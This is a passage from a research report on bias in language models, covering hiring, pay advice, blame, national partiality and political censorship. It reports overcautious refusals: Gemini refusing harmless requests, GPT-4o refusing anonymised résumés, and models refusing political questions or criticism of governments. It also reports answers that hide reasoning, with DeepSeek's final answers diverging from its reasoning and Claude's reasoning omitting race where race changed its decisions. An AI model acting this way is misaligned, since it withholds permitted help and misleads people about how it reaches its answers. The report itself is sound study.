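Token counts are probably a poor measure of prejudice. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which suggests that the count partly measures how unusual an instruction is. Claude's results suggest that it can also reflect caution about a sensitive subject. Extra tokens add expense and delay, but they do no obvious harm to anyone if the answer is the same. Even in people, the original test predicts behaviour only weakly. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues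 reviewed 217 reports in 2019 and found an average correlation of about 0.1. The token study is good evidence that learned associations survive post-training and affect how a model works through a task, but researchers have to compare a model's decisions to find out whether it treats people differently.

### Correcting too far

Attempts to remove one bias can introduce another. Early image generators tended to draw professionals as white men, so Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a wider range of people. The aim was reasonable, but in February 2024 users found that Gemini did this even when it was historically inaccurate. When asked for German soldiers of 1943, it generated images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and began to restore the feature that August. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior executive at the company,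 explained that the tuning had made no exception for requests where a range of people was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

A less visible example concerns blame. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called GAMA-Bench, for which the researchers wrote 1,298 scenarios with the help of language models. In each, someone describes their own misconduct and asks for an opinion. In one, the person has spent money that a couple had set aside to feed their bees through the winter. The researchers gave ten models two versions of each scenario, one told by a man and one by a woman, and had another model assess the replies.

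The table shows how often a reply put the whole blame on the person who confessed, in per cent.

| Model | Man, intimate conflict | Woman, intimate conflict | Man, public conflict | Woman, public conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7 | 39.3 | 70.9 | 68.2 |
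| Kimi-2.5 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 |

Across all ten models, the gap averaged 23 percentage points in intimate conflicts and 6 in public ones. Men also received more punitive words and less empathy. The results were similar when a different model assessed the replies. Three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the writer's gender mostly agreed with the automatic assessments.

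The intimate scenarios always paired a man with a woman, so changing the gender of the person who confessed also changed the partner's. The larger gap in these scenarios may have arisen because the models were harsher on men who wronged their partners, more protective of women who were wronged, or both. The public scenarios did not specify the other person's gender, so they are better evidence of how models treat the person who confesses.

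*AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an October 2026 study that separated the two causes by varying both people's genders in 11,270 disputes from Reddit. Depending on the model, the odds of blame were 9 to 52 per cent lower when the person being judged was a woman rather than a man. The odds rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2 when the other person was a woman, which would raise a 20 per cent chance of blame to between 40 and 70 per cent. Protectiveness towards women therefore seems to be the larger effect, though gender changed only a minority of the verdicts.

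Concern for a partner's safety cannot explain most of the gap in full blame, which was about 21 points for controlling a partner's money and 26 for invading their privacy, compared with 19 for minor violence. Some difference might still be defensible if a man's threats put a partner in more danger.

PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* reports that researchers found models judged violence against women more severely than violence against men. The researchers suspected that training on human feedback caused the gap, but this is not certain, and it may also come from the pretraining text. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (2025) found no general effect of gender on how Reddit users judged people's stories, but men were judged more harshly in stories about friendship and relationships. A model could have learned that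 pattern in pretraining, before anyone rated its answers.

Si and colleagues compared a small Qwen base model with its post-trained versions and found that post-training often increased the harsher wording towards men. This suggests that post-training can amplify the bias, but a comparison using one small model is not enough to establish how much it contributed to the bias in the other models. Only the developers of closed models such as GPT-5.4 have the base versions needed to make this comparison for those models.

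## Hiring and pay: how models respond to a name

Employers have long treated equally qualified applicants differently because of their names. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run the same kind of paired audit on language models, which lets them compare a model's bias with human bias.

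### The human baseline

The largest recent audit of American employers is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022). They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's biggest companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Schools, past jobs and ages varied at random, so only the names could explain a consistent difference between the two groups across thousands of applications.

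Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points means that applicants with Black names lost about one contact in twelve. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger for women than for men.

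### Who gets an interview

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed this design with 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job adverts, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair were identical except for their names. Each model played a hiring manager and answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a telephone interview.

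GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. This almost exactly matches Kline and colleagues' overall figure of 2.1 points for the human gap, though Gao and colleagues give that gap as 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

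When a model gives both applicants in a pair the same answer, the pair says nothing about which name it favours. The gap therefore depends on the pairs with differing decisions. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white applicant got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black applicant did, then:

**gap = (b − c) ÷ number of pairs**

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the gap was 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 per cent. For sex, 1,750 of 48,048 pairs favoured the man and 827 favoured the woman, a gap of 1.92 per cent.

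If the model had no preference, *b* and *c* should be about equal, like heads and tails. McNemar's test measures how far they are from equal:

**(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)**

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20. The value for race here is 186.

Names can change many decisions even when the overall gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 the white one. A general preference for Black names cannot explain the 1,460, some of which may come from reactions to particular names. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of options affects models, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64 per cent of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had picked names without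 obvious racial cues. The order in which candidates appeared generally mattered more than their names or sex.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. They did not test this, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend, but other audits of recent models point the same way. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a test in which 11 models rated women and racial minorities slightly above white men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and found that women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale, a difference that was statistically significant in four of the five models.

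A preference for Black or female applicants makes an individual's chances depend on race or sex, even if some people might welcome it as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. An employer that buys the software may not know the preference exists.

### Lower salary targets for women

Models that favour women for interviews can still advise them to ask for less money than men. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations. Most were part of the main study, which asked four models to recommend salary targets for candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher targets for men. The difference ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

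The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. They ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and stock options, relocation help and severance pay higher for men. In an earlier part of the study with open-ended questions, 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, although the prompts contained no reference to children. When 500 American adults rated the same 25 items, most of the items they associated with caregivers were ones the models ranked higher for women.

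The models used a name to guess what the user wanted, which is a problem even though such advice will suit some women and anyone can tell a chatbot what they want. Born and colleagues did not study real negotiations, so they cannot say how many women follow the advice or what it costs them.

Gao and colleagues' audit also tested three of the four models. It found no difference between men and women for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest pay gap, gave women higher scores in the Japanese study. An employer could therefore judge a model fair on interviews while the same model gives the employer's staff unequal advice about their pay.

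One possible reason is that models answer a salary question by predicting what the person would earn. Women earn less than men on average, and a model that has learned this from its training text may lower its figure for a woman. The lower figure might even be an accurate forecast, but a woman who follows it as advice asks for less, which helps to preserve the gap. None of these studies tested that explanation.

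### A name or a choice of words?

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a smaller pay gap and examined its source. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

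The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in wording as well as name. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". To separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and also combined women's names with the male wording and men's names with the female wording. The table shows the percentage by which each raised the estimate when the model played the ordinary recruiter.

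| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |

The name, title and pronouns account for 59 per cent of DeepSeek's gap (1.47 ÷ 2.50) and about a third of Llama's and Mistral's. GPT-4o mini's small negative figure could be due to chance. When the models played the senior expert, the name still had a statistically clear effect only in Llama, but the wording mattered in all four.

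A man who calls himself "understanding" would presumably lose money too, so the effect of wording is not direct discrimination against women, but it hurts them more if such words appear more often in their applications. Studies of recommendation letters have found that referees describe women in warmer and less assertive terms. An audit that changes only the name would miss this effect, just as it would miss the effect of women's phrasing in workplace emails. However, the size of the effect depends on the phrases the researchers chose, and some recruiters would reasonably treat "technical lead" as a qualification.

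Differences by race were less consistent. When models played the ordinary recruiter, the number of significant comparisons between racial groups ranged from 0 to 19 out of 30, depending on the model.

### Black men and Black women

Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 made-up résumés from 0 to 100, with qualifications assigned at random. They summarise the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). The table compares the scores GPT-3.5 Turbo gave other groups with those it gave white men. The averages assume groups of equal size.

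| | Black | White | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.38 | +0.22 | +0.30 |
| Men | −0.30 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.11 | |

Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, while Black women scored 0.16 points above white women. These differences partly cancel out, so a test by race alone would find a gap of only 0.07 points in favour of white applicants. All five models favoured women, and most scored Black men below white men.

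Even small differences on a 100-point scale can affect who advances, because many applicants score close to any cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35 per cent would pass. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, and Black women's would be 1.7 points higher than white men's.

Kline and colleagues found the opposite pattern among human employers, who penalized women more than men for having a Black name. An employer that checked its software only for the kinds of discrimination found in human hiring could therefore overlook the group the software disadvantages most.

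Black men did even worse in an audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. The models converted résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and ranked each résumé by how similar its list was to the job's. Across more than three million comparisons, white names had an advantage in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent, according to the researchers' summary for Brookings, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100 per cent of tests.

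These percentages show how often one group came out ahead, not by how much, so they cannot be compared with the percentage-point gaps above. The type of model may help explain the result, because software that only measures similarity has usually had less post-training on human ratings than a chatbot. Résumé length and how common a name is in text also affected the rankings.

### Why the results conflict

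Even for the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gao and colleagues found a bias towards men, while An and colleagues found a bias towards women. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but a difference between model generations cannot easily explain the conflict. They also used different résumés, instructions and tasks, with one team asking for a yes or no and the other for a score. Gao and colleagues' account of how bias changed over time may therefore hold only for the question they asked.

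In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models a simple screening task and told them not to discriminate, which left almost no gap between applicants of different races or genders. Gaps appeared when they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black or female applicants.

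The gaps remained after the researchers deleted the praise of diversity from Meta's page, although that praise had seemed a likely cause. They disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning.

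The wording of a job advert can also affect how models rate candidates. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, six small open models recommended women less strongly for jobs whose titles and descriptions stressed competition and dominance. Adverts that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. However, the prompts stated each candidate's race or sex, and a further test showed that these labels were the main cause. The effect could be weaker when a model is given only a name.

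Comparing only men's résumés with women's could miss a penalty that falls on both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. A Gemini model scored one underqualified résumé lower with either a male or a female name than with no name.

### Removing the bias

Telling a model to ignore sex is the easiest remedy but seems to be among the weakest. In the Japanese study, this instruction made no meaningful difference to the gap, while deleting the name removed nearly all of it. But GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of requests when a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. Even without a name, other details can suggest an applicant's race. When Karvonen and Marks removed names but mentioned a college, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges.

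Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal calculations. A model represents text as numbers, and they averaged these numbers separately for texts about Black people and texts about white people. They treated the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents race, then moved every résumé to the midpoint along it. For example, if texts about white people averaged 4 along this direction and texts about Black people averaged 2, every résumé would be set to 3. They did the same for sex.

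The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Employers can use this method only with access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers.

### Do recruiters correct a biased recommendation?

In a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21 per cent of companies said they let software reject applicants without human review. Wilson and colleagues tested how much protection this review gives.

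The researchers recruited people in the United States online and analysed the choices of 528 of them. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for each job. Two candidates were white, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Because participants had to choose three, anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to favour one group. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, so they could set the bias. The table gives the results, in per cent, for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

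| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 |
| Moderately pro-white | 74 | 75 |
| Severely pro-white | 100 | 90 |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26 | 25 |
| Severely against white candidates | 0 | 9 |

People copied a moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted a severe one only slightly. People who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were still swayed in some conditions, and hiring experience made no clear difference. Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. They appeared to choose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13 per cent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

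The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters follow software. When four candidates are equally good, accepting a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie, and nobody in the study had to work with the person they chose. Recruiters might resist more if the software passed over a clearly better candidate. Each participant saw only a few recommendations, which makes a bias hard to notice. A recruiter who saw hundreds might spot the pattern or come to trust the software. The study included only male candidates, so it doesn't show whether people would follow a bias against women as readily.

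### From simulated audits to real employers

None of these audits measured what happens to applicants at a company that uses a language model. Commercial hiring software may combine a model with other filters, and the instructions given to the model are usually secret. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that even small differences in those instructions could matter. A lawsuit against Workday, a large seller of hiring software, may reveal more about one such product.

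A paired audit also misses any disadvantage that comes from the selection criteria. A model that marks down applicants for gaps in employment would pass the audit because it treats a man and a woman with the same gap equally, but it would reject more women if more of them had taken time off to raise children. General Motors' seniority rule would also have passed, since it treated any two workers with the same starting date alike.

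The *impact ratio*, which New York City's audit rule uses, can detect such effects because it compares real applicants. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In Kline and colleagues' data, the ratio for Black applicants is 23.0% ÷ 25.1%, or 0.92. A single employer may have too few applicants to detect a gap of that size. With 200 applicants from each group, the gap would be about 46 contacts versus 50, which could easily be chance. The Wharton researchers found the ratios too imprecise for firm conclusions for this reason.

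Simulations also cannot measure how many employers rely on the same model. At present, an applicant rejected by one biased company can try a fairer one. If most companies used one model with similar instructions, they could all reject the same people, even if the average gap between groups were small.

Researchers could test the software and the recruiters together, without access to either, by sending matched applications to employers. Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran companies' application websites, which suggests that screening software did not cause the differences between employers. But they sent their applications before ChatGPT existed.

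## Disputes between countries: which side models take

Paired audits can test how models treat countries as well as job applicants. Researchers describe a conflict, swap the names of the two countries, and check whether a model judges the same act the same way. The results matter because people ask chatbots about wars and sanctions, and officials have begun to use chatbots to summarise and compare policies.

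### How researchers measure partiality

In one scenario from Bladon and Bent's *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026), a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft in its airspace, killing the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other calls the incursion deliberate. The model must answer "A" or "B" when asked which country acted more justifiably.

A single answer is weak evidence that a model favours a country, because the model may be responding to the country's role in the dispute, such as shooting down a plane, or to the order in which the countries are listed. Researchers therefore swap the countries' roles, list them in both orders and average the results. For example, a model that has no view of either country but tends to pick option A might score +1 for China when China is A and −1 when China is B, which averages to zero.

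They also reverse the question and ask which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should now name the other country. If it names China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording.

With an open model, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly. Bladon and Bent report it as log-odds:

**log-odds = ln(chance of choosing China ÷ chance of choosing the other country)**

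A score of zero means no preference. A score of +2.91 means odds of e^2.91, or about 18 to 1, so the model would side with China about 95 per cent of the time.

### Before and after post-training

Researchers had generally assumed that models pick up national bias from their pre-training text. To test this, Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with the post-trained versions the same companies released. They wrote 79 scenarios, including border skirmishes, cyber attacks and trade disputes, and tested them on all 28 pairs of eight countries in English, French and Chinese. The main results come from the 31 scenarios in which reversing the question usually reversed the answer.

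The table gives the English results for the four Chinese families, in log-odds, with the equivalent chance of siding with China in brackets.

| Model and developer | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, Alibaba | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) |
| GLM 4, Zhipu | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) |
| Baichuan 2, Baichuan | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) |
| Yi 1.5, 01.AI | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) |

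Qwen's odds of siding with China rose about 21-fold. The three Western families all moved away from China. Their chance of siding with it ended at about 6 per cent for France's Mistral, 28 per cent for Meta's Llama 3 and 27 per cent for Google's Gemma 4. All seven families except Yi moved towards their maker's side, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

The count of six out of seven is not statistically significant. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven 16 times in 128, which gives the p-value of 0.125 that Bladon and Bent report. A test that also uses the size of each shift is significant (p = 0.032). GLM may not belong in the count, because its base model behaved so differently from the other six that Zhipu may already have given it some post-training. Without GLM the count is five out of six, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 22 per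 cent of the time.

The Mistral results are unreliable for another reason. The test measures how likely a model is to begin its answer with "A" or "B", but in English the post-trained Mistral would begin with something else 91 per cent of the time. This weakness also affects Mistral's most striking result, a swing from disfavouring France in English to favouring it in French. All the models tested were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (numbers adjusted in training), so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

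Qwen's preference shrank to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1, when it wrote one or two sentences of reasoning first. Its final choices were almost even, because it tended to pick option B whichever country that was. GLM's preference grew instead, from near neutral to −2.47. A user who asks for an explanation may therefore get a quite different balance from the one in the table.

The comparison is good evidence that something in Alibaba's post-training brought out a preference for China. It doesn't show whether Alibaba intended this or it was a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness. The base model may also have had a preference that the test failed to detect.

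### Does the developer's country matter?

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, tested this less directly by asking four models to rate two policies from 0 to 100. One would create a shared platform for customs paperwork, and the other a shared system for reporting cyber attacks. For each policy, he varied only the last sentence of the prompt, which named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. The table shows the scores averaged across both policies.

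| Model | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, asked for reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

The three American models marked down policies that China or Russia supported, and DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, did not. The developer's country may not explain this difference, because DeepSeek also penalised Chinese and Russian support when it had to justify its score (last row). It wrote that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives". The same request made Gemini more lenient towards both countries. Each average covers only 20 answers, but most of the gaps are too large to be chance.

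One Chinese model is too few to settle the question. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help gaining power, taking it from someone or reducing someone else's. For example, a user might want a promotion that would displace a superior. The researchers varied the nationality of the user and of the person who stood to lose.

Models were slightly more willing to help weaken someone from the United States or one of its allies than someone from China or one of its allies. They were also less willing to help American users take power from others than to help others take it from Americans. When nobody would lose anything, they favoured American users. These differences were small, with refusal rates on the two sides of the US–China divide differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. Their direction did not depend on whether the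 developer was American or Chinese.

So models that distrust a Chinese-backed policy may still be more willing to help a Chinese user against an American than an American user against a Chinese one. One test measures how models judge a policy and the other measures whether they refuse a request, and neither gives a general score for how "pro-Western" a model is. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, and the results from Chupilkin and from Bladon and Bent suggest that this could affect the results considerably.

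### Political censorship

The developer's country makes a much clearer difference on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they launch a public service. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

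Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

False or incomplete answers may mislead people more than a refusal would, because readers have no sign that information is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts entirely, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the models from outside China.

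Censors have already removed a great deal from Chinese training text, which could explain part of this. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones in English, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules. This evidence suggests that the rules led to more refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that they cannot prove it. ChatGLM, for instance, may also have been more open because it came out of academic research.

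Models can also censor answers without refusing, which is harder to notice. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused, but its final answers differed from its reasoning, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or urged people to act. Running the model outside China does not necessarily remove the censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the censorship of DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. A foreign company that builds on such a model could inherit the censorship without knowing it.

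Western models have this problem too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked the models to write criticism of governments and leaders. They were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a repressive government or its leader. Refusing might protect a user who could go to prison for publishing the text, but it also gives users less help in criticizing the governments that tolerate the least criticism. The board did not establish whether the companies intended this.

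### The language of the question

Answers about a government can also change with the user's language. In *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On other subjects the split was about even. Tests with larger models and with real users' questions gave similar results.

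The researchers identified the training text as a likely cause. In CulturaX, a public collection derived from Common Crawl, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would miss most of them.

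Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra pre-training on such text to see whether it could change the model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news about similar events had a weaker effect. The researchers then compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders. In countries where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

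The Llama experiment shows that data alone can shift some political answers, so the title of Bladon and Bent's paper, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, is too strong. But a model may learn flattering descriptions of a government from its pre-training text without preferring that country in an invented border clash. Post-training may create or bring out that preference.

A September 2026 study covered far more languages but only one war. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half the statements took a pro-Russian line and half a pro-Ukrainian one. The score was:

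**balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements**

The score could run from −100 to +100, where negative scores mean leaning towards Ukraine. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts: −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

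Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that countries whose languages drew more pro-Ukrainian answers had given more aid to Ukraine relative to their economies (a correlation of 0.71 among 41 donors) and had voted in its favor more often at the United Nations (0.38 among 183 countries). He suggests that wartime propaganda may have reached the training text, but he did not examine that text.

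Weak performance in some languages could explain some of the pattern. A model that processes Sango poorly may give a statement a score near the middle, which would count as less pro-Ukrainian. Translation errors could also contribute, since machines both made and checked the translations. Neither problem easily explains the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, which both have plenty of text online.

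### The user's nationality

A model might also give answers that people from the user's country are likely to want to hear. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poli-Bias*, a larger study of seven open models. They wrote scenarios about war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how differently they treated the two countries.

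All seven models were less even-handed about countries in real conflict or tension than about invented or friendly pairs, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. When one country did better, it was usually Ukraine rather than Russia (86 per cent of such cases), Israel rather than Iran (89 per cent) or the United States rather than China (76 per cent). Some of this may come from the scoring model, because in a smaller sample Israel's share fell from 87 to 64 per cent when the researchers hid the countries' names from it.

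In the nationality test, the user claimed to be a law student from either the aggressor country or the victim country. The answers often changed, but not consistently in the user's favour. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means every answer moved towards the user's country, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.12. Only the largest Qwen model's score was statistically significant, with 21 per cent of its answers moving towards the user's country and 9 per cent away. Both Qwen models were also somewhat gentler on an aggressor when the user claimed to be from that country than when the user gave no nationality. The test was only in English, so a user's language may matter more than a stated nationality.

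### Lives weighed by nationality

The most widely repeated claim about national bias is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They calculated the ratio from GPT-4o's choices.

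No model gave that ratio as an answer. The researchers fitted a curve to the choices, in which the value of saving *N* people from a country is a × ln(N) + b. A larger *b* means a more favoured country, and *a* measures how much the number of people matters. If *a* is the same for two countries, the rate of exchange between them is:

**lives in country 1 per life in country 2 = e^((b₂ − b₁) ÷ a)**

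The ratio therefore depends heavily on *a*. If the two countries' *b* values differ by 0.46, the ratio is 1.6 to 1 when *a* is 1 and 10 to 1 when *a* is 0.2. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people can thus seem to value some people ten times as much as others, even if its preference between groups of equal size is slight.

The questions also gave the model no way to answer that the lives were equally valuable. When *Randomness, Not Representation* added a neutral option, GPT-4o mostly chose it. The original result is still meaningful, because a model with no preference should split its forced choices evenly, and GPT-4o's leaned in a consistent direction. Such a leaning could affect how a model ranks cases for a hospital or aid agency. The choices are evidence of an association with nationality, but they are a poor guide to how many people a model would let die.

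### When is a difference a bias?

A model may treat two countries differently because of relevant facts about them. In one Poli-Bias scenario, an air force drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building. When the attacker was Yemen, a Qwen model's answer included a comment that Yemen's forces have no such capability. Its answer about Saudi Arabia did not include one. Poli-Bias counted this as unequal treatment, although the comment was reasonable and the legal conclusion was the same for both countries. Such one-sided objections affected 22 per cent of one Qwen model's answers about countries in conflict or tension.

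Equal scores are not always the right target either. Russia invaded Ukraine, and equal agreement with both sides' statements would not reflect that, so a lean towards Ukraine does not by itself show that a model is biased. The variation between languages is harder to defend. The facts of the war are the same in Russian as in Ukrainian, so at most one of the two scores can be right.

A country's record can justify distrust on some subjects and not on others. Claude Sonnet's scores in Chupilkin's first experiment mostly followed that distinction. Compared with American support, Chinese support lowered its score for the customs platform by 8 points and Russian support by 1. Its scores fell much more for the cyber attack reporting system, where a hostile member could exploit shared information. Gemini took 48.5 points off the customs platform for Russian support, which is hard to justify for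 a plan to simplify export forms.

When Bladon and Bent replaced real country names with invented ones, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, while Mistral favoured "Bretherland" most. The invented countries had no history, so the models could judge them only by the sound of their names.

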